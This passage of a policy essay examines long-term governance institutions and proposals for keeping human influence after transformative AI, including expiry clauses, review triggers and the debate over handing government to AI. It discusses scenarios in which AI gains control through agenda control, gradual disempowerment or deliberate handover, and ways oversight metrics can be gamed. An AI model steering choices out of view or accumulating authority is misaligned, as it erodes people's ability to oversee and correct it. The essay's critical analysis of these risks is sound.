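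It is unclear whether the committee has led anyone to plan further ahead, and its survival for over thirty years is not evidence that it has. *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?* (Arter 2000) relied mainly on a questionnaire and interviews with the committee's own members, who may not be the best judges of its influence. Later research on such committees has mostly described how they arose and what they do. A member who studies ageing or automation for four years could carry that knowledge into a ministry, but that effect would be very difficult to trace.

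### The Welsh act after ten years

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, including a more equal, healthier and more prosperous Wales. They must consider the long term and try to prevent problems. A commissioner advises them, and the Auditor General examines how they set their objectives.

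The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) published the latest official review, *Fit for the Future?*, in March 2026. The review found good practice in places but no system-wide change. The Auditor General had similarly reported in 2025 that the act was influencing long-term planning and daily decisions, but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit thought. The commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee's inquiry that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals.

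Even the good practice may not be due to the act. Several witnesses said they could not tell whether a particular decision resulted from the law or would have happened anyway, and there is no equivalent country without the act to compare Wales with. The pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living also drew attention away from long-term plans during those ten years, so the act might have done better in calmer times.

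Some of the effort has gone into paperwork. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing an assessment and a plan takes up nearly half of each five-year planning cycle. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which an organisation uses the language of the act while undermining it. Any duty to consider the future carries this risk, because it is easier for an inspector to check that a report has a section on the long term than to check whether anyone used it.

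The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the act. The body must cooperate and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, conducted two reviews, and her successor has conducted none. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action, and a count of reviews leaves out those cases. Nobody has successfully used the act to challenge a public body's decision, although campaigners have tried with planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

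Money limits the commissioner as much as the law does. His office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. He used to save for expensive reviews, but a change in accounting rules means he can no longer hold reserves. Ministers also control his budget, so a government that found a commissioner troublesome could cut the office's funding without abolishing the post.

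The government also refused a proposal, supported by the Auditor General, to protect spending on prevention. Its reasons were not obviously short-sighted, since councils had asked for fewer restrictions on their money and officials thought it very hard to separate prevention from other spending. Still, prevention has no protected budget, although the law was written partly to encourage it. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), a press release about the review, says that public bodies still fail to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures.

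Witnesses split fairly evenly on whether the commissioner needs more power. Supporters of the present arrangement said that public bodies cooperate with the commissioner as an adviser but would become defensive if he had enforcement powers. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, cited Israel as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and transferring responsibility for his appointment and funding from ministers to the Senedd.

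### Central banks

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise before an election, as the theories of Nordhaus and of Kydland and Prescott explain in different ways. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to unelected officials. A parliament can take this power back, but it has to change the law in public, and investors may demand higher interest as soon as it tries.

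Early evidence on independent central banks was encouraging. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared the records of industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse.

Economists still disagree about whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued that both come from a politically powerful financial sector, because lenders lose when inflation erodes what borrowers owe them. If he is right, a country that passed a law making its central bank independent, but had no such financial sector, would gain little. British inflation had already fallen from about 24% in 1975 to below 3% by the time the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, so independence cannot explain that fall, though it may have helped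 keep inflation low afterwards.

A central bank's legal independence matters less than how politicians treat the people who run it. Studies of developing countries found that legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, and that how often governments replaced the governor was a better one. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 even though the central bank was legally independent, and official inflation passed 80% in 2022. The dismissals removed people who might have raised interest rates sooner, though they were not the only cause of the inflation.

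Governments can delegate to a central bank partly because everyone can see whether it is doing its job. In Britain, ministers set the inflation target, now 2%, and the bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. A separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Elected politicians keep control of the goal and can judge the result without understanding how the bank reached its decisions. When inflation exceeded 11% in late 2022, the bank was heavily criticized but kept its powers.

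The Welsh commissioner has nothing like this. Public bodies choose their own objectives, over periods that range from under five years to more than a decade, and they do not have to measure themselves against the national indicators. Walker said this makes it impossible to assess their progress. If he tells a council that it has neglected the future, the council can point to a different objective that it has met.

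Like the Welsh goals, human influence over institutions is harder to set a target for than inflation, although parts of it could have one. For example, a parliament could require caseworkers in the benefits office to catch at least 80% of planted mistakes in a test run by an outside inspector. The office might then train its staff to recognise planted mistakes and neglect everything else. People also disagree about how much human influence is enough, whereas most accept that inflation should be low.

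### Asking people to speak for the future

Researchers in Japan have tried to change how people make decisions, without setting up a permanent body. Their approach, Future Design, asks some participants in a discussion to speak for a future generation. In a laboratory experiment that Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more money for the groups after them. Ordinary groups chose the sustainable option 28% of the time, compared with 60% for groups in which one member had to negotiate on behalf of future generations.

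The change is large for such a simple instruction, but the stakes were small, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Four in ten groups still took the higher payment.

The best-known municipal trial took place in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a shared plan. The 2060 group put more weight on long-term problems and persuaded the other group to accept many of its proposals. This is encouraging, but people who choose to attend such a workshop are probably more interested in the future than their neighbours, and the workshop cannot bind the next town council.

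Future Design avoids the objection that Israeli legislators raised, because nobody outside the discussion gains power over it. It should work best on problems that people neglect because they have not thought about them. It would help the hammer manufacturer in the earlier example less, because imagining herself in 2060 would not stop her competitor from buying robots.

### The United Nations and the European Union

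World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024. According to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), it was the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. Tilbury was formerly Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations.

The Secretary-General had proposed a Special Envoy to promote long-term thinking. In the declaration, governments "took note" of the proposal, which committed them to nothing. Shortly afterwards, a senior official said the appointment would come within weeks, but in June 2025 the budget committee declined to fund the post. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks this part of the declaration, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. Tilbury found no further progress by August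 2026.

Other work continues with less publicity. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of countries pressing for the declaration to have some effect, and UN agencies are supposed to name staff responsible for future generations. Governments will review progress in 2028. Early in 2026, the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)* still listed the first step in preparing for that review, collecting information from UN agencies by 31 March, as not started.

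The European Union, which already had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, moved faster. In 2025 it convened 150 randomly selected citizens, who made 24 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). The Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) followed on 5 March. According to the strategy, short election cycles encourage a short-term outlook, and the costs of neglect accumulate gradually. The Commission promises an index of fairness between generations, continued checks on how major proposals affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028. It will also ask its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI.

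FRFG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for future generations, points out that the strategy has no direct legislative force. In *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, JESC, a Jesuit centre that had lobbied for such a strategy, welcomed it but complained that it never defines intergenerational fairness and consists mostly of coordination and exchanges of good practice. JESC said the real test would come two months later, when the Commission revised its rules for preparing legislation.

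The Commission published the revision on 28 April. In Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno explains that only major new laws and substantial revisions now need a full assessment of their effects. "Targeted" changes get a lighter one, and the Commission can waive the assessment in exceptionally urgent cases, with political context allowed as a reason for urgency. The Commission decides which category a proposal belongs to, and the board that checks the quality of assessments cannot question that choice. Alemanno founded The Good Lobby, which runs a campaign jointly with JESC, so he and JESC are not independent critics, but the change in the rules does not depend on their opinion of it.

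Less than eight weeks after promising to consider the long term more carefully, the Commission made it easier to skip the procedure in which it would do so. The strategy clearly describes the problem of short horizons, so a lack of awareness cannot be the reason. Alemanno attributes the new rules to trade pressure, security concerns and a political mandate to make Europe more competitive. His explanation fits the view that competition, more than myopia, keeps governments from acting on slow harms.

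### Whether power gets a body closed

The four national bodies suggest that governments close or weaken institutions with real power and leave advisory ones in place. Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman both had real power. The commission was closed, and the ombudsman lost its independence. Finland's committee and the Welsh commissioner, which can only advise, still exist. If this pattern held, a body strong enough to protect human influence from a government would be closed or weakened before it could do so.

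Four cases are weak support for the claim that powerful bodies are more likely to lose their position. If power made no difference, and two of the four were bound to lose their position for other reasons, there would still be a one in six chance that those two were the powerful ones. The cases are also famous partly because they fit this pattern. People who write about future generations often cite Israel as a warning, and they would have less reason to mention a powerful body that had worked quietly for decades.

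It is not hard to find cases that break the rule.

| | Closed or weakened | Still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Could block or decide | Israel's commission, Hungary's ombudsman | Bank of England, German Constitutional Court |
| Could only advise | US Office of Technology Assessment, UK Sustainable Development Commission | Finland's committee, Wales's commissioner |

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on the effects of new technology for over two decades, until Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The British government withdrew support from its Sustainable Development Commission, which closed in 2011. The UN's envoy would also have been an adviser, but governments declined to fund the post. The German Constitutional Court, which has binding power, ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030, and the government changed the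 law. In this table, institutions with more power were no more or less likely to survive. Different examples could restore the pattern, which is a reason to distrust both results.

The bodies also differ in ways that may matter more than their power. Israel's commissioner could object to bills in many fields, so he could quarrel with almost any minister or committee. A central bank controls one instrument, in which far fewer opponents have a direct stake, and lenders support it. The German court protects many rights besides those of future generations, so a government that attacked it over climate policy would also alarm people who care about those other rights. People not yet born cannot lobby, so a body that represents only them depends on allies who may leave office.

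Funding is a recurring weakness. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost, Congress closed its technology office by cutting off its funding, the UN envoy never got a budget, and the Welsh commissioner cannot save for his own reviews. Withholding money attracts less attention than repealing a law, and a government can present it as thrift. A body with its own income would be harder to weaken this way, although a determined parliament could still take that income away.

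A fairer test would start from a full list of bodies, including proposals that parliaments rejected. Researchers would rate each body's powers before looking up what became of it, and compare survival over the same number of years. There are enough cases to make this worthwhile. According to the Commission's strategy, more than a third of EU countries mention future generations in their constitutions or have institutions dedicated to them, such as Malta's Guardian of Future Generations. The researchers would also need to record what each body changed while it existed, because a commission that improved several important laws in five years could have done more good than a committee that met for thirty years and changed none.

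## Proposals for governing after transformative AI

Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A government could then use machines for nearly any kind of official work, and most proposals for that period try to keep people involved in decisions that no longer need them. No government has tried these proposals under such conditions. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect their own remedies to help only partly. Sahoo more ambitiously proposes redesigning institutions to give up some speed and efficiency.

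### Slower government on purpose

Sahoo proposes writing protected budgets for prevention into the constitution and letting only a supermajority change them. Suppose a country reserves 1% of public spending and requires two-thirds of parliament to move any of it. After a bank failure, 60% of members vote to spend the reserve on relief, but the motion fails, so the analysts who study slow problems keep their jobs through the crisis. Sahoo accepts the drawback that long-term bodies would hold money that people urgently need elsewhere.

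A finance ministry could get around the rule by relabelling emergency repairs as "resilience". The rule would also have to protect trained staff as well as spending, because a prevention agency could otherwise spend its whole protected budget on AI systems and employ nobody able to question them.

Sahoo's second proposal reserves some high-impact decisions for human deliberation. Sahoo argues that deliberation is a public good that weakens when people stop practising it, and does not claim that people decide better than AI. But high-impact choices are rare, and a cabinet that faces five a year will not stay in practice on those alone, so a government would have to reserve ordinary cases too. If a benefits caseworker handles 1,000 claims a year and decides one in fifty unaided, that is 20 claims a year, which may be too few to stay in practice.

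Officials can also deliberate seriously over options that AI has already narrowed. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, calls this agenda control in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Homeland Security News Wire). A minister who compares three plans may never learn that the system discarded forty others. As a precaution, officials could write down their own options before they see the system's list, although this takes time and they may soon put little effort into it.

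To prevent value lock-in, Sahoo proposes separate forums in which regions, sectors and generations keep debating what they want from government. AI systems would process information for the forums and point out implications, but people would do the deliberating. A simple model of the benefits office shows what a forum might change. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid, and suppose that refusing a valid claim does w times as much harm as paying an invalid one. The expected harm is 1 − p from paying and wp from refusing, so the system should refuse a claim when

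p < 1/(1 + w).

If w is 4, the system refuses claims that are less than 20% likely to be valid, and if w is 9, the cutoff falls to 10%. Better data can improve the estimate of p, but choosing w requires a judgement about what people owe one another. If officials set w at 4 in 2026, a later forum could raise it to 9 after hearing from disabled claimants.

That works only if the forum has legal power over w and the office still employs someone who can find w in the system and change it. The forums may also disagree. If pensioners want 9 and young workers want 3, someone has to combine the answers. An AI system that summarised the debates would gain some of the agenda control that Boudreaux describes.

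Sahoo's last proposal would put barriers between economic, political and cultural power, so that a loss of human influence in one domain doesn't spread to the others. Capital controls would limit the flow of money between domains, companies would face restrictions on political speech, and cultural institutions would govern themselves. But the barriers could also block useful influence, as when readers' subscriptions pay for a newspaper that exposes a minister. In the United States, as Kulveit and colleagues note, companies have a legal right to political speech, so the speech restrictions might need a constitutional amendment.

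The barriers also need a state strong enough to enforce them. Sahoo argues elsewhere that using one domain to regulate another fails because the regulator has the same myopia, but Sahoo does not reconcile the two positions.

### Limits on AI and taxes on its revenue

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in particular fields, and limit what AI systems may own or trade. They identify the main weakness of such laws as the incentive to evade them, which grows with the value people must give up to comply. An insurer might obey an oversight rule that added $2 to the cost of a claim, but if the rule added $200, its managers would look for someone to sign files unread. The limits would therefore be weakest where AI had the largest advantage over people, which is also where people would need them most.

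A progressive tax on AI revenue could give people an income and pay for their continued participation in important sectors. It would also make people dependent on the state, as described earlier, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If half the population stopped paying, it would lose 40% of its revenue and would have to negotiate. If, after automation, it raised only 10% from people and 90% from AI companies, the same tax strike would cost it 5%. Most households would then live on a monthly payment from the state, and the government could punish protesters by stopping their payments.

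Parliament could instead give citizens shares in AI companies, so that their income did not pass through the treasury. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that citizens could rely on ownership. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A government that did not need its citizens could also confiscate their shares.

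Paying for human participation addresses the dependence more directly, because people who do necessary work can refuse to do it. But if an AI system could replace a subsidised nurse within the hour, her strike would achieve little, and her wage would in effect be a welfare payment.

### AI delegates and forecasting tools

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence, for example with AI delegates that argue for their interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. Scott Alexander describes a detailed version in *Against Against Handover*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Each citizen would train a delegate by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and the points on which they disagree. The delegate would negotiate with other citizens' delegates and vote as the citizen would if they had more knowledge and thousands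 of spare hours. Citizens could override their delegates at any time.

Delegates would read the parts of a ballot measure that voters don't, so they would immediately find a clause that benefits the group that wrote it. Alexander imagines a Californian measure called the End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, near the bottom, $10 billion to the group behind it.

It would be harder to tell whether a delegate was faithful. A delegate is supposed to vote as the citizen would if better informed, so a surprising vote could be wise or faulty. Like the caseworkers, citizens might override their delegates less each year without knowing which surprising votes were faulty. Shared faults would matter more than individual ones. Suppose a million voters are evenly divided and 5% of delegates vote wrongly. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, typically moving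 the margin by a few hundred votes. If every delegate runs on the same model and the errors all favour one side, the margin moves by 100,000.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, would rather have billions of AIs working for individuals than one or two in charge. These separate delegates would help with shared faults only if different organisations built them. Delegates could also make frequent direct votes practical, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run. It might leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had already distorted.

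One proposed forecasting tool is the conditional prediction market, in which bets count only if a stated event occurs. For example, traders could bet in two markets on whether the benefits office will be able to clear a week's claims without AI in 2032. Bets in the first market would count only if parliament passes a staffing law, and bets in the second only if it does not. Each contract pays $1 if the answer is yes. Prices of 70 cents in the first market and 40 cents in the second would imply that traders think the law would go with a 30-percentage-point higher chance of success. The organisers would refund all bets in the market whose condition was not met.

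The law might not have caused all of those 30 points, because a government that already valued skilled staff would be more likely to pass it and would probably do better even without it. Markets are also poorly suited to the slowest harms. At 5% interest, a certain dollar in twenty years is worth about 38 cents today, and a trader with a better forecast would have to tie up money for two decades to profit from it.

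### Authority that expires

Existing arrangements usually continue if nobody reconsiders them, and an AI system in a benefits office would be no exception. An expiry date would reverse that default. Parliament could let the office use AI recommendations for six years and require it to stop unless members voted for renewal.

Some American surveillance powers have expiry dates. In 2015, when one power came up for renewal, Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records. It renewed another, which covers foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date can force a legislature to reconsider a power, but the legislature is more likely to renew it than to end it.

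If the office has lost its skilled staff by year six, renewal may be the only realistic choice, because refusing would stop disability payments. Managers who foresaw this could let skills lapse, like the hospital managers in the earlier example. A partial expiry would be a more believable threat. If parliament did nothing, 10% of claims would go back to human staff in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on. The office could expect to decide 5,000 claims without AI, and would need people who knew how.

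In November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). A parliament could apply the last criterion by setting earlier expiry dates for delegations to AI that are harder to reverse. For example, it could authorize a system for six years if an office could stop using it within a month, and for two years if not.

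Expiry works better when parliament has figures to judge by. A law could require every office to publish indicators of human influence on a fixed date, so that a minister could not delay publication until the figures looked good. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that the safety organisation Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how much AI has already automated. A threshold then links a published figure to an action, such as an independent review. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He cares most about the trend, because each act of delegation can be sensible by itself.

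### A review from start to finish

Suppose parliament lets the benefits office use its AI system on three conditions. The office must publish the share of recommendations that caseworkers overrule. If that share falls below half of the first year's figure, an outside inspector must begin a review within thirty days. If the office fails the review and does not improve within a year, the partial expiry begins, unless parliament votes to stop it.

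| Year | Recommendations overruled | Change from the year before | Compared with year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | | 100% |
| 2 | 14% | −1 point | 93% |
| 3 | 12% | −2 points | 80% |
| 4 | 11% | −1 point | 73% |
| 5 | 9% | −2 points | 60% |
| 6 | 7% | −2 points | 47% |

No single year looks alarming, but the figure crosses the 7.5% threshold in year six. The inspector must find out whether the system has improved or the caseworkers have stopped paying attention. She asks experienced people from outside the office to decide 2,000 claims without seeing the system's recommendations. At an hour per claim, this takes one person a little over a year or ten people about six weeks.

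Suppose that all 3,500 recommendations the caseworkers overruled in year six were mistaken. If the caseworkers still caught 80% of mistakes, as they did in year one, the system would have made about 4,400 mistakes, and the panel should find about 175 in its sample. The panel finds 233, which implies about 5,800 mistakes, of which the caseworkers caught only 60%. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference.

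Both explanations are partly right. In year one, the system made about 9,400 mistakes and caseworkers missed 1,900 of them. By year six, it made far fewer mistakes, but caseworkers missed about 2,300. Claimants were therefore worse off even though the system had improved, and no one could have learned this from either the falling overruling rate or the system's rising accuracy.

The inspector publishes her findings and gives the office a year to get back to 80%. The office trains its staff and has them decide one claim in ten unaided. If a second panel finds that they still miss too much, people will again decide 5,000 claims a year, with no further vote needed. If the first panel had found only 175 mistakes, the review would have ended there, and the office would have kept its system with no new duties.

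Managers who wanted to avoid all this would have several options.

| What the office does | What happens to the figures | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It has staff change trivial details, such as payment dates, in 250 more files | The rate rises from 7% to 7.5%, so there is no review | Counting only changes to a decision or an amount |
| It lets AI settle 20,000 easy claims alone and stops counting them | The rate rises from 7% to 11.7% | Publishing how many decisions nobody reviews |
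| It discourages overruling in the first year, so that the starting rate is 10% | The threshold falls to 5%, and the review comes in year eight | Having an inspector measure the starting rate |
| It warns staff which test files contain planted mistakes | The test results improve, but the real work does not | An outside panel that examines real claims |

Removing the easy claims is the most worrying trick because it increases delegation while making the indicator look better. Boudreaux's measure of how many kinds of decision a system handles would help detect this. A target can also do harm even when no one intends to deceive. If managers press caseworkers to keep the rate above 7.5%, some will overturn correct recommendations and harm claimants.

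### Appeals that never change the outcome

A review or appeals process can also make delegation to AI easier to defend, which Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering". Suppose 2,000 people a year appeal against decisions made by a benefits office's AI system. The office enters every appeal in a public register, and an auditor examines each one. Few people notice that the auditor is another AI system or that only ten appeals succeed. The minister cites the register as proof that the system is accountable, and extends it to housing and child support.

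The argument is plausible, although Sahoo gives no example of it happening. Appeals may rarely succeed because most refusals are correct, so a low success rate does not prove that the process is a sham. An outside panel could test this by examining 500 random refusals. If it found 40 of them wrong, or 8%, an appeals process with a lower success rate would be failing, because people who appeal should have at least as good a case as the average person refused.

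The power to correct similar cases matters as much as the success rate of appeals. If each successful appeal obliged the office to reopen every refusal made for the same reason, ten successes could change thousands of decisions. Like the appeals process, the renewal vote could make the system look more legitimate without changing it, if parliament renewed the office's authority every six years without reading the reviews.

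### Four objections to every design

The table gives rough answers to four objections. Most of them depend on the details of a law.

| Design | Would a short-sighted government adopt it? | Does it survive competition? | Does it reduce voters' influence? | Could it fix today's values in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected budgets | Unlikely, as they tie up money now | Yes, if small | Yes, because a minority can block changes | It may fix today's idea of prevention |
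| Reserved decisions | Mainly for rare choices | Poorly where speed matters | No | Unlikely |
| Value forums | Yes, if they only advise | Yes | Only if members are unrepresentative | They exist to prevent it |
| Barriers between kinds of power | Unlikely | Poorly, as money can move abroad | Yes, if they restrict too much speech | Yes, if the state controls culture |
| Limits on AI authority | Perhaps after a scandal | Poorly without agreements between states | No | Unlikely |
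| Taxes on AI revenue | Yes, as they raise money | Only if companies cannot easily leave | Yes, if people come to depend on payments | Unlikely |
| AI delegates | Perhaps, if voters like them | Yes | Only if they are unfaithful | Yes, if they stop learning |
| Forecasting tools | Yes, as they are cheap | Yes | Only if forecasts replace votes | Only if the questions never change |
| Expiry and triggers | Yes, if the cost comes later | Yes, for local services | No, as parliament decides again | The indicators may outlive their use |

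A government that ignored everything after the next election would find taxes on AI revenue the easiest design to accept. They raise money immediately, and American evidence on disaster relief suggests that voters reward direct payments. But this design is also the most likely to make people depend on the state. Expiry dates are fairly easy to pass too, because such a government loses nothing it cares about by choosing a date after the election. The later government that faces the consequences may cancel the rule, but it would have to do so publicly.

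Sahoo argues that institutions that respond sensibly to their incentives cannot escape the trap, so it is unclear why they would vote for the deliberate waste that Sahoo's reforms involve. The best reply is that they could adopt the reforms early, while they still have enough independent experts to see the reason for them.

The most serious objection to limits on AI is that countries that adopt them could fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the states whose people have the least influence have the most powerful economies. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 3% a year because it restrains delegation to AI while the other grows at 5%, the second economy will be 47% larger after twenty years. If the second grows at 10%, it will be 3.7 times as large as the first. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon, quoted by thezvi,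 makes a similar point about organisations. He says they tend to give more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goal, because doing so has been the best predictor of success.

Some safeguards would reduce growth by less than two points. The inspector's panel needed about 2,000 hours of work, which is too little to affect a country's military or economic position. A rule that slowed air defence or scientific research could affect that position greatly. Countries could therefore keep people practised in the work of courts, schools and benefits offices without waiting for their rivals to do the same, but they would probably need an agreement before they limited AI in their armies.

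Protected budgets take some power from today's voters, much as the Israeli commission did when it delayed bills. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of parliament can preserve spending that everyone else opposes. Such a rule is easier to justify if it leaves future voters more choices and if people know how to repeal it. Restrictions on political speech are harder to justify on these grounds, because they make it harder to campaign for repeal.

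Designs that leave values open to change also allow them to get worse. A forum that can correct a moral mistake made in 2026 can also introduce one in 2050, perhaps because AI systems have persuaded its members. Sahoo proposes spreading the debate over many separate forums so that no single campaign captures them all. This would slow good changes as well as harmful ones.

### AI as an aid to foresight

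AI could also help governments overcome myopia. A system that read every file in the benefits office could report wrongful refusals that auditors missed and forecast their number fifteen years ahead. Information about Hurricane Katrina's cost made Americans somewhat more willing to pay for preparedness, and AI could produce such information cheaply for many slow problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees AI as an aid to citizens. In a post on X, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he refers to his earlier essay on using AI to gather opinions, resolve conflicts and find common ground.

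AI advice would do more to reduce salience bias than to lengthen governments' horizons, since a government that ignores what will happen in fifteen years will also ignore a good forecast of it. An AI adviser serves the aims of whoever consults it, so a minister who cared only about re-election could ask it to time a burst of spending before the vote. This might make Nordhaus's political business cycle more precise.

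Long forecasts are also hard to check. People can test a system's forecast of next month's claims within weeks, but would have to wait until 2050 to test its forecast for that year. Officials who relied on the system for long forecasts would lose practice at making their own and have less basis for rejecting a bad one. The argument for AI advice is therefore strongest where people can test the advice within a few years or where several independently built systems agree.

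### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If AI could judge the long term better than politicians, people might let it decide as well as advise. This idea, "handoverism", became the subject of a public dispute in late 2026. Alexander defends it in Astral Codex Ten and distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity even at the expense of human interests, which he rejects. He sees the state as a provider of order, coordination and redistribution, and thinks people can reasonably automate it if these services improve.

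He offers five proposals, from the weakest to the strongest. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that AI could replace the workers and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need. His weakest proposal, which differs from their remedy, is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself and not to any person or group. He accepts that this is already a kind of handover. It would also require someone to define democracy in advance, and the soldiers might have to apply that definition to a disputed election decades later.

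Alexander's second proposal would let an AI run for president. He asks readers to imagine a candidate that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and has better judgement than its human rivals. The hypothetical skips the main difficulty, which is knowing whether a real system has these qualities. Still, people who object only that AI would govern badly would have little reason to reject such a candidate. Alexander thinks that fifty more years of politics declining at its recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation, so he does not treat human rule as the safe choice.

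Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that nobody has explained what role most people's consent would play. She quotes Alexander's strongest proposal, in which people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was aligned would let it arrange the world as it saw fit, and asks how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that a permanent transfer could deprive later generations of the chance to choose. This objection would apply even if everyone in the first generation had agreed.

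Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, calls the expectation of a handover "the silent consensus" in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. He argues that competition could lead to a handover without anyone planning it, even if researchers aligned AI systems. His account of how this could happen closely resembles that of Kulveit and colleagues.

Ball argues that people should stay in charge even if machines are more intelligent, because people built the civilisation they live in and a citizen does not lose her standing when a neighbour has better judgement. This answers Alexander's hypothetical candidate better than doubts about AI competence do. But Ball admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge beside vastly superior machines, and his argument does not explain how they could.

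On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed people would and should safely hand authority over to AI. Anthropic disputed the portrayal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Amodei replied the same day that handing government to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have long promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, whether the ruler is a person or a machine.

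Leaders of rival companies also rejected a handover. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagreed with a gradual handover, and that preventing it would mean accounting for competitive pressure, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He also warned that people might cede control "intentionally or accidentally", in a podcast interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a handover and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

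These statements reveal little about what the companies will do. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic, but his criticism of slogans could also apply to Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that "The Plan is No Plan". He considers every alternative he has seen unstable or worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor and contain the others. Mowshowitz objects that this would need a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

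Amodei separates governing from automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He opposes handing governing to AI and has mixed views on automating tasks. The distinction is hard to maintain in a benefits office, where deciding one disability claim is a task, but deciding 50,000 a year is a large part of how the state treats people who cannot work. A country could reject government by AI in every election and still reach something close to it if its offices each automated their own decisions.

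A time limit would meet part of Teslo's objection to a deliberate handover. A country could elect Alexander's AI president for a single four-year term and forbid it to change that limit. Voters would have a real choice at the next election only if people could still run the ministries without the AI, so the country would have to keep training officials it might never need.
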